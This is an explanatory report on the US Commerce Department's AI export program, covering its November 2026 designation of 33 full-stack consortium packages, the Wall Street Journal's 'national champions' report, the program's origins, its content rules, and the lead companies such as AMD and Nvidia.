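# The Trump administration's AI "national champions" plan of November 2026

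## What was reported and what the government announced

The American SI Exports Program is a US Commerce Department program for selling American artificial intelligence abroad. Groups of companies assemble packages of AI technology, the department chooses among the packages, and American officials then offer the chosen ones to foreign governments and businesses. The program was called the American AI Exports Program until the autumn of 2026, when federal documents began using "SI", for "Super Intelligence", in place of "AI".

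On Sunday, November 15, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that President Donald Trump's administration planned to name more than two dozen American AI companies "national champions". The next day, the Commerce Department designated 33 packages led by 19 companies, but did not use the phrase "national champions". It is not immediately clear whether this was the list the Journal had described.

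### The Journal's report

A national champion is usually a company that a government backs so that it wins markets for the country. The phrase has other senses, including one in the export programme's own rules, but the Journal's reporters, Yoko Kubota and Amrith Ramkumar, used it for American AI firms that would get Washington's help against Chinese rivals. They relied on unnamed people familiar with the plans. These people expected Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to make an announcement within about a week, though the timing could change, according to Stan (2026) in *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be named AI national champions, WSJ reports*, an article for the technology site The Next Web.

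The Journal named five of the companies. Nvidia designs the chips on which most leading AI models run, and was to be a central member of the group even though its chief executive had resigned days earlier. Amazon and Microsoft rent out computing power from large data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic build models and are best known for their chatbots, ChatGPT and Claude. *川普政府擬將輝達等逾20家AI公司列為美國「國家冠軍」* (吳, 2026), a summary for the Taiwanese site Newtalk, pointed out that the rest of the list and the criteria for inclusion remained unknown.

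Reuters relayed the story but said it could not immediately verify it. The Jerusalem Post ran the Reuters item under the headline *Donald Trump to name dozen AI firms as 'national champions'*, although the text has "more than two dozen". Reuters gave its warning early on November 16, before news of Commerce's announcement, so it is now weak evidence against the report.

The stated aim was to get foreign governments and companies to choose American AI over Chinese technology. The administration would bundle chips, models and other products so that a customer could buy them together. A government that wants an AI system for its hospitals, for example, has to find computing power, a model, software and a way to keep patient records safe, usually from different suppliers. 吳 names Huawei, the Chinese maker of chips and network equipment, as one of the competitors the American bundles would have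 to beat.

Chinese competition also comes from models. In October Chinese state media reported that Beijing had cleared the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax to take their models overseas, as Stan noted. Both have released open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training. When a developer publishes them, anyone can download them, run the model on their own machines and adapt it, usually without paying the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access over the internet, so customers depend on their prices and terms. A foreign buyer may therefore weigh a paid American service against a Chinese model that is free to download but needs expensive machines to run.

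### Commerce's announcement

The department issued its release, "Department of Commerce Designates SI Export Packages...", on Monday, November 16, and published a list of the packages on the programme's website. In a statement, Lutnick called the United States "the global leader in trusted SI research, development, and innovation". Stan (2026) quoted this three days later in *Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export ‘Super Intelligence’*.

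Each of the packages covers what engineers call the AI "stack", meaning the layers of technology that a working AI service needs. Commerce counts five:

- **Hardware:** the chips, servers and related equipment that do the computing.
- **Data pipelines:** the systems that collect, clean and label the data a model uses.
- **Models:** the trained AI systems themselves.
- **Security:** protection for the models, the data and the machines.
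- **Applications:** the software that people actually use, in a bank or a tax office for example.

A package with all five is called "full-stack". Few companies make everything in one, so they normally form a consortium. The anchor member is the American company that leads the consortium, takes responsibility for it and files its proposal. Commerce's approval of a package is called "designation", and it puts the package on the list that American officials show to foreign buyers.

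The 33 in the announcement are consortia, each with its own package, and several companies lead more than one. *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency IANS, counts 19 distinct anchor companies on the published list, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake. The number of firms with a stake in the programme is larger, because the 19 exclude companies that only supply a layer to someone else's package.

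Commerce presented the 33 as an initial group. The Chinese financial news service Cailianshe also wrote of a "first batch" in 新浪网's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026). Companies had filed their proposals between April 1 and June 30, and in July the International Trade Administration, the department's export-promotion agency, reported 78 applications in *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The other 45 had no designation in November, but Commerce had not necessarily rejected them all, since a first batch implies that others may follow.

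The 33 consortia won a place on a sales list. The International Trade Administration opened the competition in April with a notice, *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia*, explaining that US government representatives would present designated packages as a standing offer. Commerce calls this offer a "menu" on the programme's website, American AI Exports Program, and foreign governments can choose whether to order from it. According to IANS, selection gives a consortium access to government support but not an export contract.

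The support has three parts. American officials will promote the packages in talks with other governments, and Commerce will refer the companies' requests for federal financing ahead of others and review their applications for export licences faster. A company needs an export licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce agency, to ship advanced AI chips and certain other goods to restricted destinations. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a BIS rule released alongside the designations, extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for chips going to companies with American headquarters. So an Indonesian company that orders a package containing advanced American chips may have to wait for BIS before the hardware can leave. A shorter wait could decide whether the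 sale happens, though BIS can still refuse the licence.

Commerce also announced a second way to take part, the "on-demand" consortium, and said applications would open on November 30. The 33 November consortia are "pre-set", meaning each formed in advance and keeps a complete package on offer. An on-demand consortium forms for a particular deal once there is a foreign customer, and has to supply only the layers that deal requires. A security software company could join a single sale this way without first finding partners for chips and models.

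### Whether the champions and the packages are the same list

The benefits are the best evidence that the champions plan and Commerce's scheme for AI consortia are the same. According to 金融界's *特朗普政府拟推出AI“国家冠军”计划！英伟达、微软、亚马逊等20多家巨头入选* (2026), a Chinese financial site's summary of the Journal's article, champions would get quicker approval of export licences, government help in foreign markets and access to federal financing. The summary attributes these details to the website that Commerce had set up for the plan. The front page of Commerce's site, *Accelerating American AI across the world*, offers designated consortia the same three benefits, described as priority export licensing, government advocacy and access to federal financing. It would be odd for the champions' benefits to come from this website if the champions belonged to another scheme. The account is second-hand and may contain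 translation errors, but the summariser is unlikely to have invented the website.

Other details of the reported plan also match the export programme. 金融界 adds that the government had first announced the plan about a year earlier without naming companies. That roughly describes the export programme, which dates from an executive order of July 2025 and had no published list of designated packages before November 16. The same department is in charge of both, and both involve selling chips and models in bundles. The announcement came within the week that the Journal's sources had predicted. Microsoft, one of the five companies in the Journal's report, leads at least one of the packages.

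On the morning of November 16, EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia Among More Than Two Dozen* (2026) treated the champions plan as part of the export programme. This adds little evidence that the two are connected, because the outlet could have inferred it from the same public material. Stan, writing a few hours earlier, described the programme alongside the plan but did not equate them.

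The Journal reported more than two dozen companies, but Commerce's list has 19 lead companies. The Journal's sources may have included some of the other consortium members, which would explain the difference. They may instead have been counting packages, although "more than two dozen" would be an odd way to describe 33 packages. The list may also have changed before publication. Each explanation is plausible, but nobody involved has publicly confirmed one.

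Commerce's announcement did not use the phrase "national champions", though it was the natural place to name them if that was the intention. The phrase may have been only shorthand used by the Journal's sources. Commerce also had a practical reason to avoid it, since the programme's rules already use "National Champion Enterprise" for certain foreign companies. On November 19, three days after the designations, Stan still wrote that Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic were "reportedly set to be named" champions. She offered no new reporting and linked back to her own earlier article, so the sentence is weak evidence for a second list.

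No separate list or naming ceremony had come to light by November 19. One could still follow, since the Journal's sources had allowed for delay and a later event would be consistent with Commerce's announcement. A second list with companies that belong to none of the packages would be strong evidence of a separate scheme. Without such a list, the Journal had very likely got early word of the export programme's first designations.

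The Commerce Department designated packages rather than individual companies. A company can lead several packages or supply parts to one led by a competitor, and firms that missed the first round can enter through the on-demand route. "National champion" is therefore a loose description, because the term usually means one favoured company per industry, and Microsoft and IBM both lead consortia on the list.

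### Why official documents say "Super Intelligence"

An executive order of September 29, 2026 made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's official term for artificial intelligence. Commerce Department staff adopted the term quickly. The page for the department's new export office, International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026), dates from March and was last revised on October 2, three days after the order. The file name of the image at the top is still "National AI Center".

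In writing about the future of AI, superintelligence usually means a system that far outperforms humans at nearly every intellectual task, but the federal term does not imply that ability. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) uses "super intelligence (SI) chips and servers" for the advanced chips and servers that companies already buy for AI work. *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026) uses "Super Intelligence (SI) Partnership" for an agreement that allows exports of American semiconductors worth tens of billions of dollars. The Salesforce package on the November list, which offers AI agents for business and government work, is a "Super Intelligence" package in the same sense.

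The change is also incomplete. The summary of the November chip rule refers to "SI semiconductors" and "SI models", but Bureau of Industry and Security officials kept "AI" in the name of the "AI Diffusion Rule", a Biden-era regulation they were formally withdrawing. Cailianshe still called the scheme the American AI export programme when it reported the designations on November 17. The call for proposals, the 78 applications and the July statement all predate the switch, so anyone tracing the scheme's history has to search under both names.

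## How the export programme came about

The export programme dates from July 23, 2025. That day the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which set out more than 90 policies for federal agencies, and Trump signed an executive order to put one of them into effect. The Commerce Department opened a website in October 2025, invited proposals in April 2026 and closed the first round on June 30, 2026. During this period the administration began to use the term "national champions" to mean other countries' companies.

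### The plan and the order

The plan called on the Commerce and State departments to work with industry on "secure, full-stack AI export packages" for American "friends and allies", as MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported at the time. *Promoting the Stack*, an explainer from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), quotes the procedure the plan outlined. Commerce would collect proposals from industry consortia and select some. The State Department and the government's export-finance agencies would then help arrange deals that met American security requirements.

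The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy gave the reasoning in its review of the administration's first year, *Trump Administration Science & Technology Highlights* (2026): "the true measure of AI leadership is domestic and global adoption". On this view, building the best models would be worth much less to the United States if other countries ran their hospitals and tax offices on Chinese ones.

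Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), turned the recommendation into an instruction. One of its stated aims is to reduce dependence on AI "developed by our adversaries", though it never mentions China. The Commerce Department had 90 days to set up the programme, in consultation with the State Department and the White House science office. It then had to issue a public call for proposals and give consortia no more than 90 days to respond.

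Besides offering all five layers of the stack, each proposal had to name its target countries or regions, list the federal help it wanted and comply with export controls. It also had to explain who would build, own and operate the data centres. This is likely to matter a good deal to a foreign government, which has less control over a data centre that an American company owns and runs.

The Secretary of Commerce selects the packages in consultation with State, Defense (now the Department of War), Energy and the science office. More departments are involved in this choice than were involved in setting up the programme. The order requires only consultation, so formally none of those consulted can veto a package.

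Commerce can put a package on the list, but other agencies control most of the money and decide whether the package gets a loan. The order gives the job of financing packages to the Economic Diplomacy Action Group, a committee of agencies under the Secretary of State. Its members are supposed to support the chosen packages with loans, guarantees, equity investments, insurance against political risks abroad and other help. The order adds no funds and tells agencies to use the tools they already have.

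### From the launch to the close of applications

Commerce launched the programme on October 21, 2025, 90 days after the order. At first it consisted only of a new website and a request for information, a formal notice asking companies and the public for comments. The International Trade Administration (2025) published the request in the Federal Register a week later. Nextgov's headline, *New AI export marketplace looks to connect domestic AI firms* (2025), overstated what existed, because the marketplace had no packages to sell.

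The order had set no deadline for the call for proposals, and Commerce took another five months to issue it. During that time it also set up the National AI Center in San Francisco, close to many of the companies it wanted to attract. Bloomberg Government's *Commerce Department Plans National AI Center in San Francisco* (2026) described the preparations in January, when an unnamed official said Commerce would also base AI export staff in other American cities. The Center opened in March and received the consortia's proposals.

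The centre is now the National SI Center. The International Trade Administration presents it as the main point of contact for American AI companies that want the government's help with exports. Its staff come from the Commercial Service, Commerce's corps of trade specialists, and work with colleagues posted abroad to introduce companies to foreign buyers. At the end of July, Moksh Jawa, Commerce's chief technology officer, said the centre would also help AI companies work with federal agencies, according to MeriTalk.

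The department had said on March 16, in *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), that its call would cover both pre-set and on-demand consortia. But the call that opened on April 1 covered only pre-set consortia, and the International Trade Administration left on-demand consortia to later guidance. A company with a single foreign deal in mind therefore had to find partners for a complete package or wait.

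William Kimmitt, the under secretary in charge of the International Trade Administration, said in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026) that he wanted the world's next AI infrastructure to rest on "American technology, standards, and values". The Export-Import Bank, which lends to foreign buyers of American goods, was also getting ready. It started its ExportAI initiative on May 21, while the call for proposals was still open, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

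By the deadline, consortia had submitted 78 applications. David Fogel, the assistant secretary of commerce for global markets, told a congressional hearing in July that this was "probably three times" the department's internal estimate, which implies an estimate of about 26. IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reports that the applicants included small and medium-sized businesses as well as the major AI companies.

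The number itself is not in doubt, although Fogel had an obvious reason to present the response as a success and Commerce had not published its estimate beforehand. It is good evidence that American companies wanted to be in the programme, but much weaker evidence of demand abroad. Applicants did not have to name a foreign buyer, and Commerce had not limited the number of packages it might designate, so a company risked little by applying beyond the cost of preparing the proposal. The same company could also join several consortia. Some applicants may have preferred the on-demand route if it had been open.

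The hearing raised the more practical problem of overseas staffing. The Foreign Commercial Service, which is responsible for the programme overseas, has about 200 people and is present at roughly a third of American diplomatic posts. Fogel replied that its offices still covered about 95 per cent of the world economy. That is reassuring for large markets, but less so for the poorer countries where the administration also hopes to sell AI. The same staff also have to promote other American exports.

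Commerce also fell behind its own timetable. It had planned to check each proposal for completeness within 14 business days and to decide within another 60 days, so a complete proposal filed on June 30 should have had an answer by about September 20. The department published its first designations on November 16. The unexpectedly large number of applications may explain some of the delay.

In February the administration had hoped to move faster. It planned a new branch of the Peace Corps, the government's overseas volunteer service, to help countries use the American AI they had bought. MeriTalk reported then that volunteers would begin work abroad in the autumn of 2026, after the programme's first sales. But the programme had no list to sell from until late autumn.

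### Whose national champions?

The OECD's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Pro-competitive Industrial Policy* (2024) defines industrial policy broadly, as government intervention to improve how key sectors perform. One form is backing a national champion, for example with subsidies or public contracts. In return, the state expects the company to serve the national interest as well as its shareholders.

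France often backed national champions in the decades after the Second World War. In 1966 the government was worried about relying on American computers, so it brought several small manufacturers together in a new company, the Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique, and supported it with subsidies and state orders. The company never caught up with IBM. In the mid-1970s the government agreed to merge it with Honeywell-Bull, an American-controlled computer maker.

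Many governments now have a similar worry about American AI. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, tried to address it in February 2026 at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, a meeting of governments and technology companies. He argued that the whole AI stack is too complex for any country to realistically build alone, and that a country which insisted on trying would fall behind (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He said countries should adopt the best available components now, "while your national champions work to develop their own".

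Kratsios said that such a country would still have "real AI sovereignty". American companies could build data centres that the country would own, sensitive data could stay inside its borders, and local developers could adapt American models to local languages. He offered poorer countries new financing and technical volunteers, since they mainly lacked money and expertise. Richer countries, he said, were more concerned about what would happen to their own technology companies.

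The National Champions Initiative was meant to address that concern. Kratsios promised that "no country has to choose between completing the stack and developing domestic AI", because partner countries' companies could join the American packages. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) directed Commerce to include each country's leading AI companies in a package customised for that country. For instance, an Indian developer might supply the language model in a package for India, while American companies supplied the chips and security software.

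This is a reasonable offer to a country that would have to import most of its AI anyway, but it doesn't remove the dependence. A government that owns its data centre will still need replacement chips, and Washington can restrict them if they come from American companies. Kratsios's idea of sovereignty is mainly about owning and using the technology, so a government that worries about being cut off will also want some assurance about supply.

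When Commerce wrote the rules in April, it still used "national champion" to mean a foreign company, but it narrowed the offer. A "National Champion Enterprise" is a foreign company that provides the main hardware or the models in a package for its own home country, and Commerce allows this only in exceptional cases. Other foreign companies can join a consortium without the title. Partner countries therefore still had a share, but American companies would normally lead in the most valuable layers.

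In November the Wall Street Journal used "national champions" to mean the American sellers. This is closer to the ordinary meaning, since Washington would be backing its own companies, but it reverses what Kratsios had said in Delhi. Under the February initiative, the champion in the Indian example would be the Indian developer, which would earn part of the revenue and gain experience it could use in later products. If the champions are Nvidia and OpenAI, India is mainly a customer, and its own developers may have to compete with companies backed by the American government.

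Commerce's announcement did not withdraw the provision for foreign champions. A foreign government could read the November headlines as a sign that the offer had changed, but that would be premature. A single package could have champions in both senses, with an American company leading it and a local one supplying the model.

The phrase also fits badly with how the administration describes its policy at home. In May Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, wrote that on AI and cybersecurity Trump and his administration were "not in the business of picking winners and losers" (Bloomberg Government, *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won't Pick Winners in AI Race*, 2026). Commerce can argue that it set no cap on designations and that rivals can all get in, but it still chooses which packages American officials will promote.

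Officials have been just as inconsistent about China. *White House Hails India as Tech Powerhouse, Key to Global AI Strategy* quotes Kratsios as saying of the programme, "We do not see this as being about any one competitor". Five months after the Delhi summit, Fogel told Congress that the United States had to come first "vis a vis China". The difference probably reflects the audience more than any change of policy, because the order had aimed from the start to displace adversaries' technology. Many of the governments Washington hopes to win over trade heavily with China and have good reason to prefer Kratsios's version.

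## What a package must contain and how Commerce chooses

The International Trade Administration published the rules for the first round in a call for proposals in the Federal Register on April 10, 2026. Some rules, such as the ban on Chinese companies, are strict, but others, including the test for American hardware, leave officials a lot of discretion. The final decision depends on whether Commerce thinks a package is in the "national interest", which it judges without a formula.

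### Who can offer a package

A pre-set consortium has to cover all five layers of the stack, even if a customer later buys only two of them. Commerce promised to interpret the layers "expansively", which makes this requirement easier to meet. For example, the hardware layer includes cloud services, so a consortium can rent out computing power instead of selling machines. According to the Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia* page, the model can be large and general or more specialised.

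A consortium has no minimum number of members, and one member can supply several layers, so a large enough company could in principle offer a package alone. However, the company that provides the biggest share of a layer by value must be a member. If a cloud company buys chips and rents out the computing power, it is probably the provider, so the chip designer can stay outside the consortium.

The anchor member must affirm that it has done business abroad and can manage delivery in several countries. It must also be an American company with an American parent. The US subsidiary of a Japanese electronics firm could therefore join a consortium but couldn't lead one. A company that belongs to several consortia can play a different part in each. According to its *FAQs*, the Department of Commerce expects members to have agreed to take part but only encourages anchor members to supply evidence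 of this.

Companies from a country of concern cannot be members, subcontractors or local partners. The ban also covers companies based elsewhere if such a country, its companies or its nationals hold a majority interest. Commerce took its definition of a country of concern from the 2026 defence authorisation law. Pillsbury lists China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Maduro-era Venezuela. Another law firm's summary, Cassidy Levy Kent's *Commerce Calls for Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026), mentions only China. Pillsbury's list is probably right, since it refers to the statute. The difference hardly matters in practice, because China is the only one of these countries that sells much AI equipment abroad.

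The rules on Chinese parts are less clear than those on Chinese companies. Applicants must disclose any product in the hardware layer that comes from a company in a country of concern, which suggests that Commerce does not reject every such product. A Chinese maker of fans or cables probably does not count as a "subcontractor", so a consortium can use its parts as long as it declares them, but the notice has no definition that would settle this. The full title of the law firm Simpson Thacher's memo *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) adds "excluding PRC companies and technologies", which seems slightly too strong for hardware. Pillsbury advised applicants to review their supply chains because Chinese companies have a significant share of the world's hardware market.

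### The hardware test and chips from Taiwan

Commerce presumes that a package has enough American content if the applicant makes "reasonable efforts" and shows that at least 51 per cent of the hardware layer's value is American. The threshold applies to the layer as a whole, so a package can still meet it if one component is mostly foreign.

The International Trade Administration already required 51 per cent American content for foreign-made products that American firms promote on its trade missions. Its Advocacy Center, which supports American companies bidding for foreign contracts, has a similar presumption at 50 per cent, according to the center's guidelines.

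Deciding what counts as American is difficult. Nvidia and other American companies design most of the leading AI chips, but factories in Taiwan make most of them. The notice defines US content as value "originating from U.S.-based manufacturing", including American inputs, assembly and related services. Read literally, this definition means that a chip made in Taiwan has almost no US content.

But the notice also refers applicants to the Commercial Service's definition, and an earlier version of that definition was much more generous. *STEP U.S. Content Definition/Formula* (2019), a guide to a Small Business Administration grant scheme, gives the earlier version. An exporter subtracts the value contributed by foreign suppliers and employees from the product's price as it leaves the factory. The remainder, including the designer's profit, counts as American.

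An invented package shows how much this matters. Suppose a consortium offers an AI system to hospitals in Kenya, with hardware worth $100 million:

- The chips cost $60 million. Their American designer pays $20 million of this to foreign companies for fabrication, memory and packaging.
- The servers cost $25 million. A factory in Texas assembles them and spends $15 million on imported parts.
- The cooling and power equipment costs $15 million. It comes from a factory in Ohio that spends $3 million on imported parts.

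| Hardware | Price | Foreign suppliers | US content by subtraction | US content if only US manufacturing counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | $60m | $20m | $40m | $0 |
| Servers | $25m | $15m | $10m | $10m |
| Cooling and power | $15m | $3m | $12m | $12m |
| **Total** | **$100m** | **$38m** | **$62m** | **$22m** |

The package passes with 62 per cent if the share is calculated by subtraction, but falls well short, at 22 per cent, if only manufacturing in the United States counts. The entire difference is the $40 million that the chip designer keeps after paying its foreign suppliers.

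Moving production to the United States would help less than one might expect. Suppose a Taiwanese-owned factory in Arizona took over $12 million of the foreign work on the chips. That work would probably count as American, because the subtraction formula depends on where suppliers are resident, and the total would rise from 62 to 74 per cent. On the strict reading, the total would reach only 34 per cent, up from 22, because most of the chips' price would still pay for design and profit.

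A strict reading would make it hard for any package built around expensive American chips to reach 51 per cent, wherever the chips were made. Commerce probably did not intend this, because the programme exists partly to sell those chips. Applicants could also argue that design is one of the "services associated with the manufacturing". Officials therefore probably use something close to the subtraction method, though the wording allows them to be stricter.

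A consortium that later applies to the Export-Import Bank may have to recalculate its American share. EXIM's *U.S. Product Content* describes a test that counts the exporter's costs, including research and administration, but not profit. More than half of each product has to be American. If $15 million of the chip designer's $40 million covers American research and overheads, and the rest is profit, the American share is $15 million out of $35 million in costs, or 43 per cent. The chips would fail this test, although they score 67 per cent by subtraction.

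Under the notice, missing the 51 per cent threshold does not automatically disqualify a package, and Commerce may ask the applicant to make changes. Reaching the threshold does not guarantee a place either. An earlier passage in the notice looks stricter, treating the hardware test as a requirement unless Commerce grants an exception for a foreign champion, and Pillsbury told its clients that a proposal "must demonstrate" 51 per cent. But the more lenient passage is the better guide because it deals directly with how Commerce decides. Fabrication in Taiwan is unlikely by itself to keep a package off the list.

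### The model test and foreign champions

For models, Commerce looks at who owns the intellectual property. The owner must be at least 51 per cent owned and controlled by Americans, and no country of concern, or company or national of one, may own or control it. Suppose the main model in the Kenyan package belongs to an American start-up, and Americans own 80 per cent of the start-up and a Gulf investment fund owns the rest. The model passes if the Americans also control the start-up.

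The consortium might also want a French developer's speech model that works well in Swahili. The developer fails the ownership test, but an exception for open-weight models, whose weights are public, lets the package include it if a company that passes the test handles deployment, integration, fine-tuning, security and support. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further for a particular use, in this case perhaps on medical vocabulary.

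There is no such exception for open-weight models from China. Commerce will not designate a package that contains a Chinese model, even if an American company runs it on American machines and no patient data leaves the hospital. The ban depends on who developed the model, so passing a security test would make no difference. It is less clear whether the ban applies if an American company heavily retrains and renames a Chinese model. The notice bars models "developed by" companies from countries of concern, and a lawyer could argue about which company developed the new version.

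Kenya might prefer its own developer to supply the main model. If that developer keeps its weights private, the consortium has to ask Commerce to accept the developer as a National Champion Enterprise. The application must explain why including the company would serve the American national interest. The Secretary of Commerce then decides case by case, after the usual consultation with other departments. Approval can lift the 51 per cent requirements for hardware and models, but the ban on countries of concern still applies and the anchor member must still be American.

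A drawback of the title is that it covers only the champion's home country, so the consortium could not offer this package in Tanzania. If the Kenyan company provided only the hospital software, it could be an ordinary member and the consortium could offer the package across East Africa. A foreign developer that hopes to sell in neighbouring countries may therefore do better with a smaller role.

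### From application to decision

Commerce first checks that a proposal is complete, and may ask for more information. Officials then consider whether the package meets the programme's rules, advances the aims of the 2025 executive order, creates national security risks, and has good enough cybersecurity. They assess cybersecurity using frameworks from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American standards agency, or comparable ones that suit the market. The reasons Commerce gives for turning down proposals cover the same points. They include a criminal investigation into whether someone associated with a member broke export controls, so a package could fail before anyone has proved an offence.

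Commerce has no fixed scoring formula and can weigh each consideration differently from one proposal or market to another. Applicants do not compete for a limited number of places, since Commerce said it would designate every proposal it found to be in the national interest.

A proposal generally has a stronger case if its target market has shown demand and American diplomacy could influence whether buyers there choose American technology over, say, Chinese technology. Each applicant must therefore describe its foreign competition, but Commerce can still designate a package for a market where the American companies would probably have won anyway. In *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, published in June, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) urged the administration to treat the programme as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that industry would pursue without it. Officials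 can follow that advice under the rules, but they don't have to.

The first designations came 139 days after the June 30 deadline, more than twice the 60-day target for decisions, but the 60 days start only once a proposal is complete. A decision on November 16 would have been on time for any proposal completed on September 17 or later. Some of the 33 packages may have been completed that late, especially if their anchor members had trouble documenting who owned each supplier.

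It is unlikely to be true of all of them. Commerce had promised to consider proposals as they came in, so a complete one submitted in early April could have had an answer in June. Some companies may have heard privately before November 16, since the notice provides for written notification and sets no date for publishing a list. Otherwise, the department probably missed its target for many applicants. The target was only a statement of intent, and the notice has no penalty for missing it.

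The 33 designations equal 42 per cent of the 78 applications, but this is not an acceptance rate, because some of the other applications may have been incomplete or still under review in November. In July the International Trade Administration promised to review every application fully. An applicant that Commerce turns down can submit a revised proposal with a short explanation of what has changed. It is unclear whether applicants can resubmit at any time or must wait for another round.

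### The on-demand track

The on-demand track for single deals opened on November 30, the date Stan had reported. An on-demand consortium could, for instance, offer just a model and the accompanying security software to a Kenyan hospital that already had enough computing power.

Commerce had planned to use one selection process for both tracks, according to law firm Baker Botts' March summary, *U.S. Launches Call For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* (2026). But the detailed tests in the April notice applied only to pre-set consortia. If Commerce carried them over unchanged, a software-only deal would have no hardware to measure, and the question of Taiwanese chips would not arise.

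It is also unclear whether officials or companies would find the deals. Baker Botts described them as opportunities that the programme identifies, which suggests that officials would find a customer and then invite companies to respond. The Department of Commerce describes an on-demand consortium as a team that industry forms in direct response to a specific opportunity, so companies might be able to bring in deals they are already negotiating. Officials would have more control over which markets get help if they found the deals themselves, but letting companies bring them in would be quicker and need fewer staff.

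A proposal with a real customer is easier to judge because officials can see who will use the technology and what for, which applicants for a standing package often can't tell them. But Winter-Levy and Tawil's concern is also more serious when there is a customer. The companies with the most reason to apply are close to signing a contract, and some would sign it without Washington's help.

### How much outsiders can check

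There are good reasons to give officials this much freedom. A strict rule on American content could exclude useful packages because of where a factory is, and a scoring formula that suits Japan might work badly for Kenya. The Advocacy Center has long judged the national interest case by case, and it can support an exporter's bid for one contract but refuse to support its bid for another.

The same freedom makes the results hard to check. Someone who sees a package on the list cannot tell from the rules whether its hardware reached 51 per cent or officials overlooked a shortfall, nor which method of calculation they accepted. Commerce has promised to notify unsuccessful applicants but not to give them individual reasons, and it protects confidential business information in the proposals. If officials favoured a well-connected company, outsiders would struggle to distinguish this from an honest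 judgement about the national interest.

The Export-Import Bank handles exceptions somewhat more openly. Its *Sub-51% U.S. Content Criteria* lists seven factors for deals in certain advanced industries with less than 51 per cent American content. A deal must meet at least one, and the applicant must explain how it will help to expand American jobs over the next three to five years. The bank still uses its judgement, but applicants know in advance what they have to show. Commerce could similarly publish the American share of each package's hardware and a sentence or two on any exception, without requiring companies to reveal their prices.

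## The companies and packages on the list

AMD, an American chip designer and one of Nvidia's main competitors, leads 11 of the 33 packages on Commerce's list. Eighteen other companies lead the remaining 22. INDIA New England News' *Indian American-Led Tech Giants Among Companies Selected for U.S. AI Export Initiative* (2026) names Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake among them. The table covers these and five others, and gives a minimum where the number of packages is uncertain.

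| Lead company | Main business | Packages it leads |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Chip design | 11 |
| Nvidia | Chip design | 1 |
| Salesforce | Business software | 1 |
| OpenAI | AI models | At least 1 |
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud computing | At least 1 |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud computing | At least 1 |
| IBM | Business computing and consulting | At least 1 |
| Palo Alto Networks | Cybersecurity | At least 1 |
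| Snowflake | Data storage and analysis | At least 1 |
| Ten other companies | Various | 10 to 14 between them |
| **Total** | | **33** |

Some companies' exact counts are uncertain, but the totals limit them. Counting one package for each of the 18 leaders besides AMD leaves only four others, so at least 14 of the 19 companies lead exactly one package, and none except AMD can lead more than five.

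A lead company doesn't have to make most of what is in its package. Palo Alto Networks sells security software and Snowflake sells data tools, so both presumably depend on other companies for chips. Nvidia is a partner in ten packages that other companies lead, and it probably supplies the chips in most of them.

### Why AMD leads a third of the packages

AMD filed separate packages with different partners, while Nvidia filed a single package with more than 50 companies. The rules allow both approaches. Each consortium must have a single anchor member, according to DLA Piper's *Department of Commerce seeks AI technology packages for export promotion* (2026), but the rules don't prohibit a company from anchoring several consortia. A consortium can have any number of members, according to a legal summary on Mondaq.

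Separate packages have some practical advantages for AMD. The Department of Commerce accepts packages for the whole world, a region or a single country, so AMD can match its partners to the market. AMD also risks less with each application, because if officials object to one partner's ownership, for example, they can hold back that package and approve the rest. In a consortium of more than 50 companies, a problem with one member could delay everyone.

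Nvidia's approach has the advantage of breadth, because a foreign ministry can look for the software it wants in one large package. The ministry still has to work out which of the 50-odd companies it needs.

These choices make the number of packages a company leads a poor measure of its importance. AMD leads 11 packages and Nvidia leads one, but Nvidia also appears in 11 once its partner roles are included. If AMD had put all its partners into one consortium, the list would have had 23 packages instead of 33. If Nvidia had filed a separate package with each of 50 partners, it would have led more than half of a much longer list. Either change could have left the technology on offer much the same.

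There is no limit on designations, so AMD's 11 did not take places from other companies and do not show that Washington prefers its chips. Sales will eventually be a better measure, along with which company's chips and models buyers choose.

### Packages from OpenAI, Amazon and Salesforce

OpenAI is the only member of its package, which consists of hosted services. Customers use the models over the internet, and OpenAI maintains the models and the machines. The package can still count as full-stack because rented computing power qualifies as hardware.

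On the day of the designations, Dina (2026) reported in *TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457MW of AMD-powered AI capacity* that the cloud company TensorWave will provide some of OpenAI's computing power over six years. TensorWave did not have to join OpenAI's consortium, probably because the foreign customer buys the finished service from OpenAI. Buying the service lets a hospital without a data centre start quickly, but the hospital never holds a copy of the model and depends on OpenAI for continued access.

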